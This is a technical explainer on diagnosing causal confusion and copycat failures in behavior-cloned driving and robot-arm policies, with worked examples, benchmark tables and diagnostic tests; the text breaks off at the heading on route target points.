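# Diagnosing Unexplained Behavior in Imitation-Trained Policies with Causal Confusion Analysis

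## How an imitating policy learns to act on the wrong cue

Imitation learning is a family of methods for building the controller of a machine, such as a car or a robot arm, from recordings of an expert, which is a human or program that already does the task well. Engineers call the controller a policy. It is a learned function that maps what the system observes (camera images, speed, joint angles) to what it does (steering, braking, closing a gripper). Behavioral cloning, the simplest of these methods, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a neural network to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith tried the idea in 1964, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe it as a foundation of large-scale robot control today.

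Behavioral cloning rewards only accurate prediction of the expert's actions. An input that predicts the expert's action in the training data without causing it is a spurious cue. Causal confusion, also called causal misidentification, occurs when a cloned policy relies on such a cue instead of the true cause.

Relying on the wrong cue does harm mainly when the policy encounters situations that the expert did not. This can happen during a rollout, a run in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. For example, a car that drifts half a metre toward the kerb receives images that a careful expert never recorded. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this dependence of observations on earlier actions breaks the usual assumption of statistical learning, that training and test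 examples are independent draws from one distribution. A difference between the situations in the training data and those encountered in use is called distribution shift.

One error can then lead to more. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) recounts that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's data accumulates on the order of T²ε errors over a run of T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later observations, the total would be Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, these totals are about 10 and 0.1 errors, respectively. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a worse result for continuous controls such as steering angles: the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the physical system is itself stable. Developers therefore distinguish open-loop evaluation,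 which scores a policy's predictions on recorded data, from closed-loop evaluation, which scores its behavior in rollouts. A policy with causal confusion can do very well in open-loop evaluation and still fail in closed-loop evaluation.

### The car that brakes when its brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which two networks of identical design learn to drive by behavioral cloning. Model A receives an image that includes the windshield and the dashboard, while model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake only when the indicator is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.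 Model B can't see the indicator and brakes for pedestrians instead. De Haan and colleagues produced the same pattern in simulated control tasks and video games.

A hypothetical example shows why training would favor the light. Suppose the expert brakes in 20% of time steps and, once braking, continues into the next step with probability 0.95. A stretch of braking then lasts 20 steps on average, so a typical 100 steps contain one such stretch and 80 steps without braking. In that time the expert starts braking once and stops once. The light in the current image shows what the expert did one step earlier, so a policy that copies it is wrong at those two changes and right in the other 98% of steps.

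If this policy starts driving with the brake light off, it does not brake, which keeps the light off, so it never brakes. If it started with the light on, it would never release the pedal. The start of braking makes up only 1% of the recorded steps, but nearly all of the car's safety depends on getting those steps right.

A policy that ignores the dashboard and recognises hazards on the road with 96% accuracy makes twice as many mistakes on the recorded data as the light-copier, but on the road it stops for pedestrians. It brakes at the first step of a hazard 96 times in 100 and, if its errors are independent from step to step, by the second step more than 99 times in 100. It also brakes needlessly in about 3 steps of every 100, which passengers would notice.

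Even if a network has access to both signals, the most accurate way to combine them never starts to brake. With the light off, the chance that the expert brakes at this step is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. If the hazard detector fires, the chance rises by Bayes' rule to 0.0125 × 0.96 / (0.0125 × 0.96 + 0.9875 × 0.04), about 23%, so not braking is still the better guess. The detector would need to be more than 98.75% accurate before "brake" could be the best guess with the light off.

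| Policy | Correct on recorded steps | Behavior when started with the light off |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the light | 98% | Never brakes |
| Detects hazards, ignores the light | 96% | Brakes for nearly every hazard within two steps |
| Most accurate combination of the two | 98.2% | Never brakes |

A policy that samples its action from the predicted probabilities would do somewhat better than the bottom row, since it would start braking in about one in five hazard steps. But anyone who chose the policy with the best score on recorded data would still get one that fails to stop the car.

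### Observing the light and setting it

De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The past state of the road and the expert's past action affect what the camera records now. Pressing the brake pedal a moment ago turned on the indicator light, and a pedestrian who was in the road then is probably still there. The pedestrian leads the expert to brake. So the graph has an arrow from the past to the light, and a chain of arrows from the past through the pedestrian to the next action. It has no arrow from the light to the action, because the expert would brake even if the bulb were blown.

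Here the past is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate though neither causes the other. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives a medical example. A doctor prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Expensive treatments then correlate with bad outcomes even if both treatments work equally well, because the patient's prior health affects both the prescription and the outcome.

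Removing the confounder's influence requires an intervention, written do(X), which sets the variable X directly so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the graph, this deletes the arrows that lead into X and leaves all the others. Kaddour and colleagues use a garden sprinkler example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs, so a farmer who finds it running learns something about the time of year, but one who turns it on does not.

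For the car, the two quantities come out as follows:

- p(brake | light on) = 0.95 and p(brake | light off) = 0.0125
- p(brake | do(light on)) = p(brake | do(light off)) = 0.20

If a passenger sees that the light is on, the expert must have braked one step ago and will brake again with probability 0.95. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on, it carries no information about the pedal. The chance that the expert braked one step ago is then the usual 0.20, so the probability of braking now is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.20, the expert's overall braking rate. The result is the same with the light wired off. Setting the light by hand therefore doesn't change how often the expert brakes, which is what it means for the light not to be a cause. The recordings alone cannot provide this comparison directly, because in them the light always agrees with the pedal. De Haan and colleagues prove,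 under mild assumptions, that a model that gets p(action | do(observation)) right must also have the right causal graph.

A rollout also changes what controls the indicator light. In the recordings, the light depended on an expert who had looked at the road, so a dark light was good evidence of a clear road. In a rollout, it depends on the policy's own last action, and the policy's failure to brake is not evidence that the road is clear. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so in the recordings p(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. A learner that doesn't know and opens box 1 at random should expect the prize with probability p(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, it predicts the prize with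 certainty. This learner cannot see what the expert knew, whereas the pedestrian is in plain view of model A's camera, and the paper treats these as separate problems. But both learners go wrong by treating their own actions as evidence about the world.

Spencer and colleagues object that the past state and action are not a confounder in the strict sense, because the policy in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues can observe every variable involved. Cloning would recover the expert's rule given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that rule. They attribute the failure to a distribution shift driven by feedback, in which the policy relies on inputs that strongly predict the action, and its own mistakes then corrupt those inputs. The arithmetic above partly supports their account, since a perfect hazard detector would score 100% and beat the light, but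 a detector has to be nearly perfect to do so.

More data does not reliably close the gap between predicting demonstrated actions and performing well. Park and Levine trained policies for simulated robot arms on an unlimited stream of new demonstrations, which rules out overfitting. Policies that also received the preceding 24 steps of history predicted the demonstrated actions better than policies without history, yet could perform worse. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may copy its previous action, or that a larger input may leave more room for unfamiliar situations, but they do not decide between these explanations. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem mainly to coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-flawless demonstrations include few of the histories that a robot creates when it makes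 mistakes. Which explanation is right affects how a developer should fix the policy. Removing the cue should help if the policy is copying, but if the demonstrations cover too little, the remedy has to make the inputs in training and in use more similar.

### Causal confusion, shortcut learning and the copycat problem

The literature uses three names for overlapping faults, often loosely. They are easiest to distinguish as nested categories, with shortcut learning as the broadest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One example is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan,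 and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. This is shortcut learning but not causal confusion in the sense used here, because the network does not imitate an expert's actions and its output does not affect the next scan.

In causal confusion, a cloned policy acts on the wrong cue, which can be anything that happened to accompany the expert's action. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence. A VLA is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, and it takes images and an instruction and produces actions. They trained it on two sets of real-world demonstrations. In one set, the camera stood at viewpoint A and the robot carried out instruction C; in the other, the camera stood at viewpoint B and the robot carried out instruction D. When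 they then gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C, so the camera position had determined the task instead of the instruction.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use this arrangement to define confusion. Training pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B. A crossed test then swaps the cues, and a policy is confused if it follows the cue instead of the task. They still find this confusion in recent VLAs, but its extent varies widely among models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data cannot fully explain it.

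The copycat problem is a narrow form of causal confusion in which the policy infers the previous action from its observation history or speed and repeats it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, illustrate it with a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The expert brakes at every step until the light changes, then drives. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every step but one, yet in use it would wait at the light forever. Similarly, some of their simulated running robots never left their resting position. Wen and colleagues expect the problem where successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the observation history reveals the past action. Two consecutive camera frames can be enough to reveal it.

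Model A is also a case of the copycat problem, because the dashboard reveals the previous action just as the history does. Wen and colleagues consider the copycat problem the most frequent form of causal confusion, which may be why the terms are used interchangeably. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as labels for the same failure. "Causal confusion" is still needed as the broader term because it covers the viewpoint case, where a developer who checks only for repeated actions would find nothing wrong with the robot.

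### Why developers find the behavior hard to explain

The usual check, measuring error on held-out recordings, does not reveal that a policy relies on the wrong cue, because those recordings come from the same expert and the cue works in them as well as it did in training. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes low training and validation loss together with poor driving as the mark of the copycat problem. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars had always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network sorted by position. More pictures with the same arrangement, however many, could not have distinguished that rule from sorting by shape.

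Two policies can look nearly the same in training and still behave differently. Park and Levine rescaled some of the position inputs of a simulated robot arm by a factor of 10 or 0.1, which neither adds nor removes information. Training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable across the versions, but success at the task differed substantially, so a developer could not explain the difference by comparing the logs.

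Reading the program does not help either. No line of code contains the rule "brake when the indicator is on", which exists only as the joint effect of many learned weights. The cue may also be something a person would never think to mention. An engineer watching a robot arm reach for the wrong object looks at the objects and the instruction, but hardly at the camera's position. Geirhos and colleagues report image cues so fine that people can barely see them. Adding a sensor or a few seconds of history makes the policy worse in these cases, although people would expect the extra information to help.

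A developer diagnosing a cloned policy's unexplained behavior first has to establish that a spurious cue is to blame, and not one of the other things that make cloned policies fail. The developer then lists candidate cues, drawn from those that have misled driving and manipulation policies before, and tests each one by changing it in the input while keeping everything else fixed. If no candidate comes to mind, a systematic search over possible causes can replace the list, although it will not find a cause that the expert perceived but the sensors never recorded. Measurements inside the network can show where the cue enters the computation, and the demonstrations show how it came to predict the action. Changing the data or the training makes sense only after these steps. The developer then checks the repaired policy in closed loop before deployment and decides how much the analysis has established.

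## Deciding whether a spurious cue is to blame

The main sign of causal confusion is that extra input, such as the policy's speed, its recent history or another camera, makes the policy behave worse in rollouts without making it worse at predicting the expert's actions on held-out recordings. Its predictions usually improve. An input that helped for the right reasons would normally improve both prediction and behavior.

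To check for this sign, a developer trains two policies that differ only in whether they receive the input, then scores both on held-out recordings and in rollouts. The rollouts take most of the effort. A developer needs about 90 per policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 50% success rate from a 30% one at the usual 5% significance level.

### Policies with and without the extra input

De Haan and colleagues ran this comparison on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill; on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the version they call confounded, the policy also received the previous action, as an extra number in the input for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit in the corner of the screen for the games. In the other version, random noise replaced the extra number, which kept the input the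 same size, and the game screens had no digit. Both versions used the same network design and demonstrations.

All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to match them, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss but earned less reward. De Haan and colleagues knew the cue caused this gap because they had planted it, but a developer who finds the same gap in a real system can only suspect a spurious cue.

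For a more realistic case, they reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game's navigation system was the expert and supplied 2.5 million frames. The policies received a front camera image and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the drawing also showed the car's recent path or a road map. Each policy then drove ten rollouts in each of eight places that were not in the training data, and each rollout lasted about ten minutes of game time. If the car stayed stuck for 30 seconds, the game's AI took over, which counted as an intervention.

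| Overhead drawing includes | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and pedestrians only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Also the car's recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Also a road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 ± 4.49 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |

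The perplexity column lists the average negative log-probability the policy gave the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history gave the expert's action a typical probability of 43%, and the one without gave it 37%. History improved the predictions but more than doubled the rate of interventions. When the overhead drawing always had north at the top, history again improved the predictions, and interventions rose by about half, from 1.70 to 2.56 per 100 m. The distance column has no stated unit and does not match the intervention rates if read as metres, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the distances themselves.

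The set-up makes several other explanations unlikely. The game paused while the network computed, so slow computation could not have delayed the actions, and all the policies shared one low-level controller. The training data also included recoveries from deliberate errors. Wang, Devin and colleagues blame overfitting to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence of causal confusion. The table doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it doesn't show what the policy used the history for. In the table's map row, the average intervention rate also more than doubled, though with a very wide spread, but the predictions became slightly worse instead of better, so the main sign of causal confusion is missing. The network may never have learned to use the map well.

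Policies that control robot arms can have a similar problem with information about the arm's own position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies that received the arm's position as well as camera images failed completely when the table was at a new height. Manually shifting the position input to match the new height helped a great deal. So did adding random noise of up to 5 cm to the height input, without harming performance at the original height. The policies had apparently linked absolute positions to the demonstrated movements.

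Adding an input that reveals the previous action does not always harm a policy. Spencer and colleagues cloned policies from 25 expert runs per task, then added the previous action to the input. In MountainCar the average reward went from −107.8 to −105.4, a negligible change given a spread of about 16 around each figure. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the average reward fell from 5349 to 4451 and varied more between runs. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. A cue can therefore be harmful under one training set-up and harmless under another, so a developer has to fully train the policy in question both with and without the cue, then compare the two.

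### Other faults that can look the same

Small errors can build up into a failure without any spurious cue. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, this lowers its score on a measure of progress by about 2%. Over a whole route, the car may miss a green light, wait out the red and run out of time. To test for accumulating errors, a developer can restart the policy from recorded states shortly before the failure. If these errors are the problem, the policy acts correctly at first and fails only after drifting from the recorded path. A policy that copies its previous action fails while still on the recorded path, at the steps where the expert starts or stops an action.

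How fast errors grow depends on the data and the network. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's rule exactly. With enough data its error falls to zero, and there is nothing left to accumulate.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network can't represent the rule exactly, but the expert visits every state that the policy reaches, if only rarely. If the policy reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the expected number of errors over T steps is at most TCε, where ε is the error rate on the expert's data. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and C = 5, that is 0.5 errors, compared with 10 in the worst case.
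- In the hard regime, the network can't represent the rule and the policy also reaches states that the expert never visited. The worst case of T²ε errors then applies, unless the expert can say what to do in the policy's own states.

A developer can get a rough idea of the regime by logging the states the policy reaches in rollouts and searching the demonstrations for close matches. If there are hardly any close matches, more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help. Having so few matches does not rule out a spurious cue, since copying can lead a policy into unfamiliar states.

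Too little data or too small a network usually worsens held-out error as well as rollout performance. Repeating the paired comparison with more demonstrations and with larger networks tests for these shortages. If both versions improve and the gap between them closes, a shortage was at least part of the problem. If held-out error is already near zero and the gap persists, a spurious cue becomes more likely. A closing gap does not rule out a spurious cue, because some of de Haan and colleagues' confounded policies also caught up when they had enough demonstrations.

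The policy may also lack information that the expert used. In that case, held-out error stays high however long the training runs, and supplying the missing information improves both prediction and rollouts. A developer can also ask a person to do the task using only what the policy receives. If the person fails too, the input is inadequate. If no sensor recorded what the expert reacted to, selecting different inputs from the existing data won't fix the problem. Some tasks require memory, including all seven on which Sobol Mark and colleagues tested their robot policies. Removing the whole history from a policy for such a task will make it worse because the task depends on that history, so the comparison should remove only the part that reveals the previous action.

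In many situations the expert could reasonably have done more than one thing. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy trained to minimise squared error will predict the average and drive into the obstacle. The test is to collect nearly identical recorded situations and plot the expert's actions. If the actions form two clusters and the policy's action lies between them, the remedy is a policy that can represent both options. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that scores on recorded data often penalise a valid alternative to what the expert did, so a policy that represents both options can score badly on recordings and still drive well. Causal confusion instead produces a policy that scores well on recordings but drives badly.

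Finally, the fault may lie outside the policy, in a sensor, a delay, the controller or the test itself. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, takes its thresholds for passenger comfort from other benchmarks. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that the earlier work it reviews does not examine whether such thresholds still measure in closed loop what they were calibrated to measure. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, reports that the surrounding cars in its simulator replay recorded movements and cannot react, so if the policy's car stops correctly at a light but sets off late, the car behind runs into it.

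Two replay checks distinguish such faults from a fault in the policy. In the first, the developer feeds recorded sensor data through the deployed system and compares its outputs with those from the training code. Any difference points to preprocessing, calibration or timing. In the second, the developer sends the expert's recorded path through the controller. If the car can't follow that path, the controller or the simulator needs attention first.

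A controller that can follow the expert's path may still fail to follow the path the policy plans. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that planned paths can contain physically inconsistent points, mostly in the middle of the path, which make them hard to follow even when they score well on recorded data. Correcting the paths improved closed-loop driving enough to win a simulator competition. If a similar correction fixes the behavior, the developer has little reason to suspect a spurious cue.

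### Why scores on recorded data miss the fault

Developers often score driving models by displacement error, the distance in metres between the planned and the recorded positions over the next few seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can score well with very little information about the road. They studied nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives in which 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They trained a small network whose only inputs were a driving command and the car's ego status, meaning its speed, acceleration and yaw angle. Its average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.46 m for UniAD and 0.37 m for VAD, two end-to-end planners (models trained to turn sensor data into a planned path) that used cameras as well as ego status.

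Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs. With blank camera images, VAD could not detect anything, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed input but keeping the images raised the error to 3.19 m. The blank-image result is the stronger evidence that the planner made little use of the scene, because speed limits where a car can be a second later. A plan that is correct for half the speed will miss the recorded path even if the planner uses the scene. The images did have some effect, since blanking them raised the share of planned paths that hit the kerb from 2.47% to 3.71%, but displacement error hardly reflected this. In *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suppressing a planner's responses to irrelevant road users likewise changed the standard scores by less than 0.1 m.

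Displacement error is also a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared it for seven models with the driving score on Bench2Drive, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43), although the seven pairs of values they list give about −0.14. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few models. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

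NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, does better. It gives the planner one recorded moment, simulates the resulting four-second plan, and scores it for collisions, progress and similar qualities. Across eight models, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. Some models ranked differently on the two benchmarks, such as a cautious one called SafeDrive, which was third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. A single model's driving score can also vary by about 5 points between runs, so small differences in it mean little.

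A high NAVSIM score doesn't show that a planner reacts to traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives through the same place. The altered planner had the road layout and its ego status but no information about the cars currently around it.

| Test (higher is better) | With cameras | With memories of the place instead |
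|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| HUGSIM, routes from nuScenes | 36.4 | 32.2 |

Löwens and colleagues explain the NAVSIM result partly by the recorded ego status. If the human driver was already braking when the test began, the planner could infer that it should keep braking, without detecting the obstacle. On Bench2Drive, each route starts from a standstill, so the planner can't infer anything from its initial ego status. The two RealEngine rows without added road users are an especially useful comparison because they use the same scenes and the same short time span. The gap appears only in closed loop, where the planner's actions affect what it encounters next. But closed-loop testing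 is not sufficient, because the test must also include situations where following the cue would lead to the wrong action. HUGSIM runs in closed loop, with episodes of up to 56 seconds, yet the two planners scored nearly the same on its mostly straight routes.

The same conflict between scores can arise without any extra input. In *Lao Siji*, longer training on recorded drives gave the lowest displacement error among the related versions but also added the most at-fault closed-loop failures. Because the inputs had not changed, this is not the sign described at the start of the section. Longer training may have strengthened the policy's reliance on a cue, or it may have fitted the policy more closely to situations it rarely encounters when driving on its own.

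For robot arms, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four types of policy over 930 rollouts on a real arm. Held-out error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and it ranked the models in the wrong order. Much of the mismatch came from rollouts in which the policy never started to move. When it did start, held-out error and success agreed well. The copycat problem would produce this failure to start, though the result does not establish it as the cause. Developers should therefore report how often a policy starts separately from how often it succeeds. They should also compare predicted actions and not just the training loss, because for policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise, the held-out loss rose from the first checkpoint while the actions were still improving.

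### From symptom to next test

The replay checks are cheap and come first, because a fault in the sensors or the controller would distort every other test.

| Symptom | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system and the training code give different actions for the same recording | Sensor, preprocessing or timing fault | Compare the inputs one by one, including their timestamps |
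| The car or arm can't follow the expert's own recorded path | Controller or simulator fault | Repair it, then repeat the rollouts |
| Extra input improves held-out prediction but worsens rollouts | Spurious cue | Change that input alone and see whether the action changes |
| The policy never starts, or never stops | Copying the previous action | Keep the scene fixed and vary the speed or history |
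| The policy acts well at first and then drifts | Accumulating errors | Restart it from recorded states just before the failure |
| Held-out error stays high | Too little data or capacity, or missing information | Add demonstrations, enlarge the network, then add inputs |
| The action lies between two things the expert did | Several valid actions | Plot the expert's actions in near-identical situations |

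## Which cues to suspect in driving and in robot manipulation

Once the comparisons point to a spurious cue, the developer needs candidates to test. Controlled experiments have shown policies using some of the cues below, while for others the evidence is a handful of observed failures or an argument about the data. Nearly all of these cues are also legitimate inputs. A driving policy needs the car's speed, and a manipulation policy needs the gripper's position, so using such an input is a fault only when the policy uses it in place of whatever the expert reacted to.

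| Candidate cue | Why it predicts the expert's action in the recordings | Behavior to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The car's past motion or speed | The expert rarely changes action from one moment to the next | Never stops, or stops and does not restart |
| Movement of other traffic | Cars at a junction often set off together | Sets off on red when other cars move |
| Route target points | The expert's path runs through them | Cuts turns, or steers into an occupied lane |
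| Irrelevant road users | They happen to accompany certain roads and maneuvers | The plan changes when a distant parked car disappears |
| Camera viewpoint, background, lighting | Each task had its own recording set-up | The robot does the task that went with the view |
| The arm's own position | The table always had the same height | The arm moves to the old height |
| Usual object positions | Objects always started in the same places | The arm reaches for an empty spot |
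| A scene that implies the task | Each scene came with only one instruction | The robot does the same thing whatever the instruction |

### The car's own past motion

The problem with past motion is older than the term "causal confusion". *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) credits Yann LeCun and colleagues with first reporting it, in work on steering an off-road vehicle. They gave their network a single camera frame, which doesn't show how the vehicle has been moving.

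*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes the problem for a policy trained on about 60 days of driving at Waymo, the self-driving car company. The policy received an overhead drawing of the scene, with a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. A human driver near a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, and the spacing of the dots reveals this. A policy could therefore learn to stop only when the dots show the car slowing down, and then never stop when it drives by itself, like the policy that copied the brake light.

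Bansal and colleagues use the stop sign as an illustration and don't measure how often the failure occurs. Every version they tested was trained with the trail hidden in half of the examples, and all of them handled simple stop-sign tests well. Their paper is still good evidence that engineers at a driving company took the cue seriously.

Measurements of copying come from simulated robots instead. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from only its previous nine actions. If a policy copies its own past actions, its next action should be easier to predict than the expert's, and it was in all six tasks they tried. The squared error on the policy's actions was about an eighth of that on the expert's for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and less than a third for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn a smaller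 share of the expert's reward.

A developer can make the same measurement on driving logs, using only rollouts already recorded. The result needs careful interpretation, because a policy trained to minimise squared error averages out the expert's small irregularities. That alone makes its actions smoother and easier to predict, even if it copies nothing.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

The best-documented case in driving is the restart failure, which *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls the inertia problem. The policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. It had no history, but speed could provide the same cue. The policy can learn to apply no throttle when speed is zero, which keeps the car stationary once it has stopped.

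Codevilla and colleagues tested for this in CARLA on their NoCrash benchmark. They counted a restart failure when the car stood still without applying the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. They suggest that extra hours of ordinary driving add many more routine moments than unusual ones, which strengthens the link between standing still and staying still.

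Their breakdown of results in a town without traffic shows where the damage occurred:

| Test condition | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The timeouts in the last column include every episode in which the car was too slow to finish, not only those in which it failed to restart. More patient waiting at red lights probably doesn't explain the jump to 42%, because in the same condition the policy trained on 100 hours crossed 78% of lights on red, compared with 64% for the policy trained on 10 hours. A developer who tested only in the training town, or only in new weather, would have concluded that the additional data did no harm.

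The failure also depends on chance in training. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In dense traffic, one collided with other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop when there was no hazard. A developer who retrains a policy once and finds that it now restarts may just have gotten a better seed.

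Other vehicles can hide the problem. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which uses the same eight-second definition, explains that the movement of other vehicles, or a growing gap to the car in front, can prompt the policy to set off again after a stall. These prompts are absent on an empty road.

A policy that takes its cue from other cars can set off at the wrong time. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, examined Learning by Cheating, a CARLA policy that imitates an expert with access to the simulator's internal data. It had trouble at traffic lights mainly when no other vehicles were around, sometimes failing to stop or restart. In other cases it stopped at a red light, then drove off when the opposing traffic moved, although its own light was still red.

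Biswas and colleagues also blurred parts of the camera image to find which ones affected the policy's output. For a car waiting at a red light, one frame before the change to green, the most influential regions were mostly irrelevant, such as the base of the traffic light. They show that these failures occur but give no counts, so their results don't establish how common the failures are. The two results suggest a pair of tests, one with a light that turns green on an empty road and one with a light that stays red while the opposing cars move.

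### Past motion and speed in planners of 2025 and 2026

*Not All History Helps* (2026) finds that a planner's history is useful in steady motion but can mislead it when the car brakes, stops, restarts or begins to follow another vehicle. Copying policies in the older studies go wrong at the same moments, although this planner carries forward more than a single previous action. The paper's proposed system, StableDrive, suppresses history that no longer fits the situation.

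History can also enter through the camera images. The system in *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) combines several frames into a common overhead view. The paper reports that the network often relies on how irrelevant parts of the scene shift between frames instead of using the frames to track the car ahead. Those shifts reveal the following car's own motion, so removing the speed reading from the input would not remove the cue.

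In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave false speed readings to VAD, the end-to-end planner from 2023, and to AdaptiveAD, their own design, which processes the scene and the car's motion in separate branches. They measured displacement error on recorded nuScenes drives and tested closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. The VAD figures come from their own reimplementation, so the error with the correct speed differs from the one Li and colleagues reported.

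| Speed given to the planner | VAD displacement error | VAD driving score | AdaptiveAD driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 3.22 m | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Halving the speed reading and raising it by 50% produce nearly the same displacement error. In closed loop, however, halving it lowers VAD's driving score by about 7%, while raising it lowers the score by about half. AdaptiveAD drives better than VAD in every row, but it still loses 60% of its score when the speed reading is zero, compared with 67% for VAD. Separating the two kinds of information reduced the dependence only modestly by this measure.

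Tang and colleagues interpret the collapse as over-reliance on speed, but a false speed would also mislead a sound planner, as in Li and colleagues' test. A more informative test keeps the speed correct and changes the scene so that relying on speed leads to the wrong action, for example when the car is stationary at a light that has just turned green.

### Route target points

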